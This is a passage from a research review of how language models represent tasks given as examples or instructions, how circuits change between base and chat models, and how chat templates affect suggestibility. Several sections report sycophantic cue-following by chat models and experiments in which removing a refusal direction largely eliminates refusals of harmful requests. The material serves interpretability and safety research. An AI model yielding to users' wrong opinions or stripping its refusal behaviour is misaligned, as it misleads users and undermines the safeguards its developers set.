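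They support this with the heads' average effects in both settings. The table gives them in percentage points of probability for the right answer.

| Model | Example prompts: example heads | Example prompts: instruction heads | Instruction prompts: instruction heads | Instruction prompts: example heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.56 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
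| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.19 |

In every model, the instruction heads affect example prompts more than the example heads affect instruction prompts. Davidson and colleagues point out that the median head affects instruction prompts more, so the difference doesn't come from heads generally having larger effects on example prompts.

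However, the top heads have larger effects on example prompts, and correcting for this reverses the asymmetry. On example prompts, the instruction heads have 16–25% of the effect of the example heads, while on instruction prompts, the example heads have 28–50% of the effect of the instruction heads. The mixed vectors have a similar problem, because outputs from example prompts may carry a stronger signal whichever heads they come from.

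The direction of the asymmetry is therefore weak evidence. The stronger evidence against a single shared set of heads is that, in all four models, the example heads do much less than the instruction heads on instructions, and the instruction heads do much less than the example heads on examples. If the set were shared, the example heads should have worked nearly as well on instructions as the instruction heads did.

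### Where in the prompt the task becomes usable

Davidson and colleagues measured heads only at the last token, just before the answer. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) also examined other positions. They used Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and prompts that marked each query with "Q:" and each answer with "A:". At one layer, they copied the whole residual stream from a token in a prompt with examples to the matching token in a prompt without examples, then checked whether the model did the task.

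For most tasks, copying activations worked only at the colon just before the answer. Copying from the "Q", the colon after it, the "A" or the line break had almost no effect. Activations copied from the final colon became more useful as the number of examples grew. The exceptions were two counting tasks, where even with 32 examples the copied activations recovered less than half of the accuracy that the model had with the examples in view.

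Li and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to identify which of 14 tasks a prompt contained from a single token's activations. Once the model had read one full example, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate at all the layout tokens. Accuracy stayed high even for tasks with a shared vocabulary, though vocabulary might identify some of the others. The activations therefore indicate the task throughout the prompt, but mostly in a form that can't set the task elsewhere.

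The division isn't absolute. Activations from the colon after "Q" partly worked when Li and colleagues copied them to the final colon, so the position that receives the information also matters. When a prompt asked for several tasks in a row, the final colon carried only the first one, and representations of the later tasks formed at the commas between the answers. The experiments copied activations from one token at one layer, so they could miss representations spread across several tokens or layers.

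All of these prompts used examples. For prompts that use instructions, *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) locates a comparable "instruction vector" at the instruction's last token. A usable representation may therefore form at different points for the two kinds of prompt, although the papers used different methods.

### How a new instruction changes the activations

Changing an instruction's wording is a smaller step than replacing it with examples. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (June 2026), Cheng and Kriegeskorte studied how changing the instruction affects a model's activations. They gave three language models the same texts after different questions, such as "What topic is this text about?" (prompt A) and "What emotion does this text express?" (prompt B). They also tested three models that take images. At each layer, they looked for a single mapping that, for every text,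 turned the last token's activation x under A into its activation under B.

| Mapping | Formula | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | x + b | moves every activation by the same amount |
| Rotation with one scale | b + c(x − a)Q | turns and resizes the whole set |
| Rotation with separate scales | b + (x − a)QD | stretches each axis by its own amount |
| Affine | b + (x − a)M | mixes the dimensions freely |
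| Nonlinear | b + g(x − a) | bends the space, using a small neural network g |

To compare the mappings, Cheng and Kriegeskorte computed how much of the change each one explained on texts it hadn't been fitted to:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\|X^B - f(X^A)\|^2}{\|X^B - X^A\|^2}$$

Here each row of X holds the activation for one text. Translation explained the largest share, especially in early layers. The affine mapping added the next largest share, and the nonlinear mapping added little.

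A mapping can explain most of the change in activations between two prompts without reproducing the change in behaviour. In one test, a vision-language model saw a picture with the question "What is the capital of France?", and the researchers mapped its activation towards the one for "How many people are in this image?" When they used translation, which adds a fixed vector to the activation, the model answered "two" for every printed example. It had switched to counting but did not select the count for each picture. When they used rotation and a single scaling factor, its answers matched those from the second question's real activation in five of the seven examples.

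To test paraphrases, they fitted the mappings to three rewordings of the emotion question and measured how well the mappings predicted the activations for the original wording. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, these mappings did almost as well as those fitted to the original question, except in the earliest layers. Changing the prompt barely alters the last token's activation that early, so even a small error is large by comparison. In the vision-language model LLaVA-OneVision, the results for the rewordings approached those for the original question only in the deeper layers.

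This is good evidence that rewording an instruction doesn't necessarily change its overall effect on the later layers. But it covers only one question in each of two models, and Cheng and Kriegeskorte measured only the match between activations here, not the models' answers. They also didn't test prompts with examples.

Adding examples changes a head's output in a similarly simple way. If the examples receive a share λ of the head's attention, its output a becomes

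$$a_{\text{with}} = (1-\lambda)\, a_{\text{without}} + \lambda\, a_{\text{examples}}$$

where the first term on the right covers the rest of the prompt and the second covers the examples. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) uses an exact form of this kind, with scaling and addition at each head, to reproduce the effect of examples without processing them again. A function vector keeps only a fixed addition. The formula follows from how attention works and would hold equally well for an instruction, so it can't show that the two kinds of prompt share a mechanism.

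### Concepts that stay stable across formats

If a model forms one representation of "antonym" however the prompt sets the task, some attention heads should produce similar outputs in every format. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (*Causality ≠ Invariance*, 2026) searched for such heads in four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used examples to set seven tasks, including antonyms and plurals, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice.

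Function vectors for the same task were nearly at right angles when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. Vectors for different tasks but the same question type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in Llama-3.1-70B. Much of each vector evidently reflects the format. This large shared component can hide whether the smaller, task-specific part is stable, so it would help to subtract each format's average vector before comparing.

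Opiełka and colleagues then ranked the heads by how consistently their outputs grouped prompts by task, regardless of format. They summed the top heads' outputs to make concept vectors. Depending on the model, between zero and four heads were in the top 20 for both kinds of vector.

The researchers tested the vectors by adding them to prompts that mixed antonym pairs with French translations and ended with "salty". A function vector from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, while a concept vector from the same prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points. Concept vectors were more consistent across formats, but they generally had smaller effects than function vectors when the formats matched, and they had almost no effect on bare prompts.

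So these models contain task information that stays fairly stable across formats, but the heads that carry it aren't the ones with the largest effect on the answer. There may be other kinds of task representation too. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identifies one in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the heads that carry it are largely different from the function-vector heads.

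### Two mechanisms or one late representation

Davidson and colleagues interpret their results as evidence for different, partly overlapping mechanisms. The head sets support this interpretation, as does the poor performance of instruction vectors on prompts with shuffled examples. But the poor performance could also occur because the shuffled examples, which remain in the prompt, counteract the vector.

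The same findings are compatible with the model reaching one late representation by two routes. Examples and instructions store the task in different places, so the model may need different heads to collect it, but the outputs of those heads could still converge. Davidson and colleagues found that the shared heads tend to be in later layers, where their outputs for examples and instructions are also more alike. The paraphrase test supports the same view for rewordings, and Li and colleagues found a place just before the answer where the task becomes usable. However, Opiełka and colleagues' results suggest that the heads that drive the answer still carry a good deal of information about format at that point.

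There is fairly strong evidence that examples and instructions set a task through different mechanisms, at least for simple tasks in small models. It is still unclear whether these mechanisms lead to a common representation, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could have missed one.

Researchers could test this by swapping the task between the two kinds of prompt. For example, one prompt could set the antonym task with examples, and another could instruct the model to give the plural of "house". A researcher could use distributed alignment search on example prompts to find the directions that encode the task in a middle layer, then copy the antonym prompt's values along those directions into the instruction prompt. If examples and instructions produce the same task representation in that layer, the model should try to give an opposite of "house", as reliably as when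 the values come from another instruction. The reverse swap should work too. The two prompts need different query words, because the copied activations might otherwise carry a finished answer.

Even if the swap succeeds, the model could still have two separate sets of later components that respond to the same directions. To rule this out, the researcher could disable the later components that the model needs to produce antonyms when an instruction sets the task. If there is one mechanism from the swapped layer on, this should reduce accuracy about as much when examples set the task, and more than disabling the components for another task would. If the swap fails in every layer although swaps within each kind of prompt succeed, two mechanisms would be the better explanation.

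## Circuits in base models and in their chat-tuned versions

Davidson and colleagues built function vectors in both base and chat models. A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers train it further on instructions, conversations and human ratings to make a chat model, which is the version most people use. Researchers often trace circuits in the base model and train tools such as sparse autoencoders on it, which takes a lot of compute. If the extra training changes the mechanisms, researchers have to repeat that work for every chat model made from the same base.

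### Separating the weights from the format

Comparing a base model with its chat version usually changes two things at once. The chat model has different weights, and it normally receives its prompts inside a chat template, while the base model gets plain text. There are four possible combinations:

| | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | the base model's usual input | a format the base model may not know |
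| Chat weights | the chat model outside its usual format | the chat model as people use it |

Many studies compare only the top left with the bottom right. Let y be any measurement, such as a head's effect on the answer. Its first subscript is 1 for chat weights and its second is 1 for the template. The difference between those two corners is then

$$y_{11}-y_{00} = \underbrace{(y_{10}-y_{00})}_{\text{weights}} + \underbrace{(y_{01}-y_{00})}_{\text{format}} + \underbrace{(y_{11}-y_{10}-y_{01}+y_{00})}_{\text{interaction}}$$

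The interaction is whatever the new weights do only inside the template. It could be large, since developers train chat models on templated conversations.

*As a Language Model* (2026) tests base and chat models with and without the chat template, and finds that the template itself changes how a model refers to itself. Base models don't always give usable output with the template, though. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B answered chat-formatted prompts with gibberish. Researchers can still measure the effect of the weights by comparing the two models on plain text, and the effect of the template by running the chat model with and without it.

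### Heads that choose between the prompt and memory

In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave base and chat models exactly the same tokens, without a chat template, so only the weights differed. Each prompt contained a false claim, as in "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". A model can follow the prompt and answer "basketball" or rely on its memory and answer "soccer". Earlier work had found context heads, which promote the prompt's answer, and memory heads, which promote the remembered one.

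They asked whether chat training rewires this circuit, so that new heads take over, or gates it, so that the same heads have more or less influence. Results from earlier studies of other tasks were mixed. Fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit for tracking entities, but in arithmetic it kept the important components and changed the edges between them.

Chat training greatly changed the models' behaviour. The table shows how often each model followed the false claim when it was stated in one short sentence or in a longer passage with invented evidence.

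| Model | Short claim, base | Short claim, chat | Passage, base | Passage, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The chat models were much more likely than the base models to reject a bare false claim, but this difference nearly disappeared with the passage. Pandere and colleagues attribute this to the passage's coherence. The passages also repeat the false answer three to five times and end with a question-and-answer line, so repetition or layout could partly explain it.

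They examined the circuit with five methods:

1. Score each head by how much a small change in its output shifts the raw score of the prompt's answer relative to the remembered one.
2. Score the edges with EAP-IG.
3. Give each head a role index, described below.
4. Disable or amplify the top heads and measure how often the model follows the prompt.
5. Check the head scores with path patching.

The role index compares how strongly a head pulls towards each answer:

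$$S = \frac{\text{pull}_{\text{context}} - \text{pull}_{\text{memory}}}{|\text{pull}_{\text{context}}| + |\text{pull}_{\text{memory}}|}$$

It is 1 for a pure context head and −1 for a pure memory head. Only two or three heads per family changed role after chat training. Most of the top heads were also the same in both versions:

| Model | Context heads shared, of 10 | Memory heads shared, of 10 | Mean head overlap | Edges shared, of 50 | Edge overlap |
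|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9 | 8 | 0.74 | 38 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 8 | 7 | 0.60 | 28 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9 | 9 | 0.82 | 35 | 0.54 |

Pandere and colleagues decided in advance that a head overlap above 0.6 would count as gating and one below 0.3 as rewiring. Qwen's overlap is right at the upper threshold, but no model is near the lower one. Edge overlap is harder to judge. Random sets would share almost no edges, but the paper gives no split-half ceiling, so part of Qwen's drop to 0.39 may be tracing noise.

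Disabling heads gives better evidence that base and chat models use the same kind of mechanism. Replacing the outputs of the top five context heads with their averages made the base models follow the prompt 31 to 83 percentage points less often, and the chat models 10 to 34 points less often. The chat models started from lower rates, and as a share of the starting rate, the drops in the base and chat versions were 46% and 38% for Llama, 64% and 55% for Qwen, and 95% and 92% for Gemma. Disabling five random heads from the same half of the network changed the rate by three points or less on average.

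The evidence against replacement is good, but the evidence for reweighting is less complete. The average role index hardly changed, and in Qwen it moved slightly towards the prompt, even though Qwen's chat version followed the prompt far less. The index also can't detect a head that pulls harder in both directions. The heads might have become stronger or weaker, or earlier components might be sending them different information. Researchers could test this by running the chat model with the base model's outputs at these heads and checking whether it goes back to following the prompt. Pandere and colleagues leave such patching between models to future work.

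The overlap also doesn't track the change in behaviour. Base and chat models acted almost alike on the longer passages, but they shared about as many heads there as on the short claims, eight to ten of their top ten. Pandere and colleagues don't compare the heads a model uses for short claims with those it uses for passages. That comparison would have shown whether the wording changes the mechanism.

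### Running an anchoring circuit in the other version

Pandere and colleagues conclude that tools built on a base model "should transfer directly" to its chat version, but didn't test any. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) ran such a test in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, with circuits for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. They used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and their chat versions. A sentence about a slot machine mentioned a low or high number, and the model then answered an unrelated question by picking one of nine values. In the control prompt, a string of X's replaced the number.

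They used EAP-IG to find edges that affect the raw score of the correct option relative to the anchor's option. They then ran each circuit on the control prompt, while the rest of the model used values from the anchored prompt. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone undoes the anchor's effect on this score.

When circuits included 5% of the edges, base and chat circuits overlapped by 0.47 to 0.49, compared with about 0.03 by chance. Circuits for low and high anchors in the same model overlapped only slightly more, by 0.49 to 0.55. Transfer was less even. The table compares how well each chat model's own circuit and the base model's circuit worked in the chat model.

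| Chat model and anchor | Chat model's own circuit | Base model's circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, low | 0.89 | 1.86 |
| Qwen, high | 1.07 | 0.88 |
| Llama, low | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Llama, high | 0.86 | 0.57 |

Random circuits scored about 0, so the base circuits do contain relevant edges. But only one of the four, for high anchors in Qwen, comes close to the full effect. The circuit that scored 1.86 is also a poor match, because it shifts the answer almost twice as far as the full model does.

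Owusu and colleagues conclude that chat training changes which edges matter most. But some of the unevenness looks like noise. In base Qwen, the chat model's low-anchor circuit scored only 0.29 on low-anchor prompts, while its high-anchor circuit scored 0.78 on them. If chat training had simply moved the low-anchor pathway, we wouldn't expect the high-anchor circuit to do better on these prompts. The experiment used only 100 questions, and the 5% circuits could be unstable even within a single model.

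Transfer looks much better when Owusu and colleagues average faithfulness over every circuit size. Base and chat circuits then score 0.90 to 0.99 when tested in the other version of the model, about the same as that version's own circuits. But circuits with over 10% of the edges make up nine-tenths of the range of sizes, and large circuits transfer easily. The results for circuits with 5% of the edges are more relevant to someone who wants to edit a small set of edges.

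### Sycophancy heads before and after chat training

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that chat training can affect two parts of the same mechanism differently. They used multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly until the user stated a wrong answer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some attention heads up to layer 16 carry the stated opinion to the end of the prompt. Heads from layer 17 onwards then retrieve the answer.

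They separated the two groups by patching activations from a prompt without an opinion into two others. One stated a wrong answer, which brought out both groups. The other stated no opinion but swapped the letters of two options, which changed the correct letter and brought out only the late heads. They repeated this in the base model and compared the heads' effects:

| Measure | Early heads | Late heads |
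|---|---|---|
| Shared among the top ten | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of effects | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope of chat effects on base effects | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Average effect of top heads, base → chat | 0.051 → 0.116 | 0.117 → 0.118 |

The late heads have almost the same effects in both versions, while the early heads have larger effects in the chat model. This is close to what Pandere and colleagues mean by gating, and the effect sizes here support it directly.

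Most of the same early heads also carry the opinion when the prompt changes within the chat model. Eight of the top ten were the same when the question had no answer options, when the opinion came in a second turn, and when the opinion described the answer without using any of its words. That is only one more than the seven the chat model shares with the base model. When the user just asked "Are you sure?", only four of the ten were the same.

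However, Chen and colleagues gave the base model plain text and the chat model its template, so either the new weights or the new format might explain the stronger early heads. The template attributes "The answer is (B)" to a user, while plain text doesn't attribute it to anyone, and chat training may have taught the model to pay attention to users. Testing the chat model on the plain prompts would help separate these explanations. The late heads, whose effects were similar in both models, are better evidence, because the new weights and the new format are unlikely to have both changed those effects and cancelled out.

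The doubling of the early effect may also be an overestimate. Chen and colleagues averaged over the ten heads that were strongest in the chat model, which tends to favour that model. The slope of 1.33 is based on all the early heads, so it is a safer estimate of the increase.

### Reusing a base model's sparse autoencoder

Researchers found in 2024 that sparse autoencoders trained on a middle layer of Mistral-7B or Qwen1.5-0.5B also reconstructed the chat version's activations well, and that autoencoders trained on the chat version worked on the base model. The autoencoders failed on under 1% of tokens, mostly start-of-text markers and line breaks, whose activations are unusually large. They also failed in the first Gemma 2B model, where chat training had changed the weights much more than usual. Otherwise, reusing a base model's autoencoder on its chat version seemed reasonable.

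Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, extended this to six pairs of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and partly separated the effect of the weights from the effect of the text. Switching a base model from web text to conversations increased its autoencoder's unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model on those conversations added another 2–3%. The kind of text mattered more than the weights, although the 2–3% also includes any interaction between them.

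Reconstruction can be good even when the two versions activate different features. Galichin and colleagues gave both versions the same web text and examined the 13–17% of tokens where their activations differed most. On these tokens, only 10–50% of the features active in either version were active in both. If each version has 100 active features per token, they share about 18 to 67. The researchers call this feature drift, by which they mean that chat training changes when existing features activate instead of creating new ones.

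The overlap is low partly because the tokens were chosen for having different activations in the two models. A large set of directions can also reconstruct something new by combining old ones, so the features needn't keep their meanings. But the experiment shows why someone reusing an autoencoder trained on the base model can't assume that the same features are active in both models.

For example, Galichin and colleagues studied refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They computed the chat model's refusal direction, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests, and tried to rebuild it from 64 features of the base autoencoder. When they chose features that responded to harmful requests in the chat model, removing the rebuilt direction lowered the share of safe responses from nearly 100% to about 10%. When they chose features using the base model instead, only five were the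 same, and the share fell only to about 70%.

The base autoencoder contained useful features, but studying the base model didn't reveal which ones controlled refusal in the chat model. This comparison also has the usual confound, because Galichin and colleagues took the chat activations from the end of the template and the base activations from a line break in plain text.

### Truth directions and refusal directions

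*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a refusal direction with a truth direction, which is the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. In the truth experiments, the base and chat models received the same kind of plain prompt. The base model's truth direction classified statements in the chat models about as well as the chat models' own directions did, with differences between −2.3 and +4.7 percentage points across six datasets in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also switched the chat models' answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as effectively as using their own directions.

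Du and colleagues also patched activations between base and chat models as the models classified statements as true or false. Base activations almost always worked in the chat models, but chat activations often failed in the base models. The researchers infer that chat training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones. The results are encouraging for base-to-chat transfer, at least for simple facts.

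The base model's refusal direction transferred much less well. The table shows the percentage of requests that each chat model refused. Removing a refusal direction should lower this percentage for harmful requests, and adding one should raise it for harmless requests.

| Chat model | Harmful, unchanged | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless, own direction added | Harmless, base direction added |
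|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 1 | 95 | 100 | 8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98 | 0 | 87 | 75 | 9 |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | 85 | 4 | 13 | 68 | 27 |

Du and colleagues conclude that chat training changes the refusal direction. However, their refusal test, unlike their truth test, used different prompt formats for the base and chat models. They labelled the speakers in plain text for base Llama and used the official template for the chat model. They also took the two models' refusal directions from different token positions. Some of the contrast between the truth and refusal results could therefore come from the prompts.

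Results from the other two models suggest that format isn't the whole explanation. Their base prompts used turn markers much like those of the chat versions, but the base direction still failed in Gemma, so the weights probably matter there. In Qwen, removing the base direction worked almost as well as removing the chat model's own direction. Du and colleagues' overall conclusion doesn't reflect this result, though it may not hold for larger models, since Qwen is by far the smallest of the three.

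### How far "transfers directly" is justified

The evidence supports using a base model's results as a starting point, but they need to be checked in the chat model. The important attention heads are mostly the same after chat training, and the truth direction works in both versions. Small circuits of edges transfer unevenly, and a refusal mechanism found in the base model may have little control over the chat model. Refusal probably changes more because developers train chat models specifically to refuse harmful requests.

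Whether an intervention transfers also depends on how much the mechanism matters in each model, as well as where it is. A researcher might find the right opinion heads in a base model but underestimate their effect in the chat model, where they matter more. Researchers therefore need to test the intervention in the chat model, using its template, and compare it with one built for that model. All the models in these comparisons have nine billion parameters or fewer, and chat models with longer or different training could differ more from their base versions.

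## What the chat template's tokens do

In several comparisons of base and chat models, the chat template changed along with the weights. Although the template adds nothing to what the user asks, it affects which of its existing mechanisms a model uses, and many of the features that chat training introduces are active mainly on the template's tokens.

### The parts of a template

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) illustrates Gemma 2's template with an exchange where the user writes "Hi" and the model answers "Hello". The model receives this as one sequence of 13 tokens: a marker for the start of the text, a marker that opens a turn, the word "user", a line break, "Hi", a marker that ends the turn, a line break, the opening marker again, the word "model", a line break, "Hello", the closing marker and a last line break.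 Only "Hi" and "Hello" come from the participants, and software adds the rest. The model starts writing after the line break that follows "model".

Five template tokens therefore sit between the user's last word and the model's first. They are the same in every conversation, so the tokens themselves carry no information about its topic. However, attention heads at these positions can attend to the user's whole message, and every later token can attend to these positions. The residual streams here can hold information about the message or the coming answer. The model also predicts the first word of its answer at the last of the five positions.

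A base model has had little or no practice with the chat template. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B can't handle it, so *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* used plain prompts for that model and templated prompts only for the chat version. Words such as "consciousness" each appeared in 25–34% of the chat model's answers to introspective questions, but in less than about 9% of the base model's. The paper acknowledges that either chat training or the format could explain the increase.

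### Misleading cues and the heads that respond to them

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied how the format affects a model's response to a cue, meaning text that points to one answer without giving evidence for it. They added four kinds of cue to multiple-choice questions:

- a user's opinion, such as "I think the answer is B"
- a fake earlier answer by the model
- an irrelevant fact about a wrong option
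- a worked example in which the same question has a wrong label

The cue always pointed to a wrong option. A flip is a case where the model answered correctly without the cue but chose the cued option with it.

The responsible heads were found by patching, which replaced a head's output at the last token of the prompt with its output on the prompt without the cue. In the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, patching the top eight heads reversed 69–92% of the flips caused by the cue, while patching random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. In Llama and Gemma, heads chosen using three kinds of cue also reversed 60–98% of the flips caused by the fourth, so the four biases largely rely on the same heads. The effect was spread across more heads in Qwen-2.5-14B, where patching the top eight reversed only 44%.

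Gupta and colleagues divide the heads into readers, which mostly attend to the letter of the cued option, and writers, which mostly attend elsewhere but reverse many flips when patched. The label "reader" is only descriptive, because these heads also tend to attend to whichever letter the model is about to choose, even when the prompt contains no cue.

### The same comparison with and without the template

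The format can reverse the apparent effect of chat training. The table shows how often base and chat models flipped, in percent, on questions that both answered correctly without the cue.

| Model | Plain text, base → chat | Template, base → chat | Items, plain / template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 70 → 62 | 0 → 62 | 93 / 37 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71 → 25 | 2 → 37 | 207 / 51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75 → 58 | 0 → 48 | 173 / 40 |
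| OLMo-2-7B | 33 → 43 | 19 → 77 | 142 / 31 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51 → 19 | 46 → 14 | 254 / 207 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 25 → 8 | 20 → 15 | 294 / 88 |

Chat training seems to make Llama much more suggestible when the prompt uses the chat template, but it makes Llama less suggestible in plain text. In the four-way comparison of weights and format, the difference between these two effects, or interaction, is about 64 percentage points, though the comparison's two columns cover different questions.

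Four of the six base models answered only 11–16% of the uncued questions correctly inside the template. This left few correct answers for the cue to change, so the zeros don't show that the base models are unaffected by it. The two Qwen base models answered more questions correctly, and for them the change is in the same direction in both formats.

### Bringing the behaviour into chat format

Gupta and colleagues then trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model for only 50 steps on 200 generic assistant examples without cues, taken from a public dataset. They tested the resulting model in chat format on 400 items on which Llama's official chat model flips. Each item pairs a question with a cue.

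Across three random draws of examples, the tuned models chose the cued option 86–94% of the time, compared with 80% for a model trained on the full dataset of 939,000 examples and about 22% for the untuned base model on similar items. Even tuning on 200 examples of programming help produced rates of 81–91%. Developers could therefore make a model follow cues in chat without any training data that rewards following them.

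The choice of items inflates these rates. The briefly tuned models were also less accurate, answering 48–54% of uncued questions correctly, compared with 73% for the fully trained model. But Gupta and colleagues also tested items they had picked without looking at any model's answers. On those items, the cue raised the probability of the wrong option by 0.47 both in a model tuned on 200 examples and in the fully trained one.

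The brief training seems to rely on heads that the base model already had. The eight heads identified in Llama's official chat model reversed 54–73% of the flips in the three tuned models, while random sets reversed at most 3%. Weight copying also supports this, since the fully trained model followed cues as often as before when Gupta and colleagues gave it the base model's query and output weights for six such heads. Copying the trained model's first 12 layers into the base model raised the base model's rate of following cues from 21% to 90%. A model may learn to process the template in these early layers, but copying them also raised accuracy on uncued questions from 3% to 72%, so much of what the base model gained was the ability to answer in this format at all.

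### Removing the role tokens

A prompt can have part of the same effect without training. Gupta and colleagues put eight generic exchanges between a user and an assistant before the question, as earlier turns of the chat. As a control, they wrote the same exchanges as "Q:" and "A:" pairs inside the first user message, without role tokens. The table gives results for 383 items that they fixed before running any model. The third column shows how much the cue raised the probability of the wrong option, and the last shows flips among the items the model answered correctly without the cue.

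| Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy without cue | Rise in probability | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 48% | 0.31 | 77% of 183 |
| Base, template only | 3% | 0.06 | 0% of 11 |
| Base, eight texts as chat turns | 25% | 0.14 | 46% of 97 |
| Base, same texts without roles | 14% | 0.04 | 0% of 53 |
| Fully trained, template | 56% | 0.47 | 63% of 216 |

Because accuracy differs between the two kinds of prefix, they also looked at only the 41 items that the base model answered correctly with both. The base model flipped on 19 of these (46%) when the texts were chat turns and on none when the roles were missing. Gemma-2-2B flipped on 7 of 42 (17%) with chat turns and on none without the roles.

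This is good evidence that the role tokens matter in Llama, since the texts were identical. The model answered 53 questions correctly after the version without roles, and the cue changed none of those answers. The evidence for Gemma is thin, because the cue's average effect on the wrong option's probability was close to zero with either prefix. Gupta and colleagues hadn't planned the matched comparison in advance, and its items come from only 11 questions in each model.

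The experiment also doesn't show that role tokens alone are enough. A further test used eight chat turns in which the user stated a false fact and the assistant either agreed with it or corrected it. The base model then gave hardly any correct answers, so there was almost nothing for a cue to change. One plausible explanation for the main result is that the generic turns demonstrate the format. After eight examples of a reply following the assistant's marker, the model can predict that a reply should also follow the last marker. The "Q:" and "A:" version contains no such examples.

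Patching confirmed that the chat turns act through the same heads. Gupta and colleagues patched three reader heads and three writer heads on a larger set of items and reversed 53% of the 122 flips that the turns had caused. Patching ten random sets of six heads reversed 2% on average and never more than 7%. Patching the writers alone reversed 48%, while patching the readers alone reversed only 2%. The readers, which attend to the cued letter, therefore contribute little by themselves here, and other heads must also bring information about the cue to the writers.

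### One direction at the answer position

A small change at the last token of the prompt can have a similar effect to training. Gupta and colleagues averaged the activation at that token over prompts without cues, in both the fully trained model and the base model. They subtracted the base model's average from the trained model's and added the difference to the base model in layer 12. On 120 other items, the base model then chose the cued option 87% of the time, compared with 78% for the trained model and 18% for the base model with a random direction added instead.

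The direction probably doesn't represent cue-following specifically. A similar direction, computed from prompts that weren't multiple-choice questions, produced a rate of only 28%. The original direction may mostly help the base model answer multiple-choice questions in chat format, after which its old response to cues reappears.

An intervention that only fixes the format of a model's answers can easily seem to change its abilities. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a method that skips or repeats a model's layers depending on the question. Under the original setup, the method improved accuracy only because the answers were better formatted. When the prompt already ensured the right format, the method's first choice was always to run the layers as usual.

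### Crosscoders and features specific to the chat model

Cue-following heads are one mechanism that researchers chose in advance. A crosscoder searches more broadly for what chat training changed. It is a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models. It takes both models' activations on the same token and produces a single list of feature strengths f, but each feature j has a separate direction d for each model:

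$$\tilde h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

Here b is a constant for each model. If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base direction should shrink towards zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\ \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

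A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, and Minder and colleagues call features above 0.9 chat-only. They trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and its chat version, and showed that the usual training method produces false chat-only features in two ways:

- **Complete shrinkage.** Training penalises the length of every direction. If a feature is weaker in the base model, the penalty can push its base direction to zero although the base model still uses it.
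- **Latent decoupling.** The crosscoder can represent one shared feature as a chat-only feature plus one or more others that do the same work for the base model. The penalty gives it no reason to prefer a single shared feature.

To detect these errors, they took the chat direction of each chat-only feature and found the multiple of it that best fitted the base model's activations. They divided this by the best multiple for the chat model. The ratio is close to 0 for a real chat-specific feature and close to 1 for a shared one. Computing the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed shows which error occurred.

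The usual method found 3,176 chat-only features, and most failed this check. Minder and colleagues also trained a crosscoder that drops the length penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features per batch. Most of its chat-only features passed the check.

The surviving features include several connected with refusal, such as one for harmful requests and another for stereotypes. One responds to false statements by the user. Another responds to questions about the model's own experiences, and its activation peaks at 57 on "When were you scared?" compared with 16 on "When are people scared?" Others respond to jokes, missing information or requests for an answer of a certain length.

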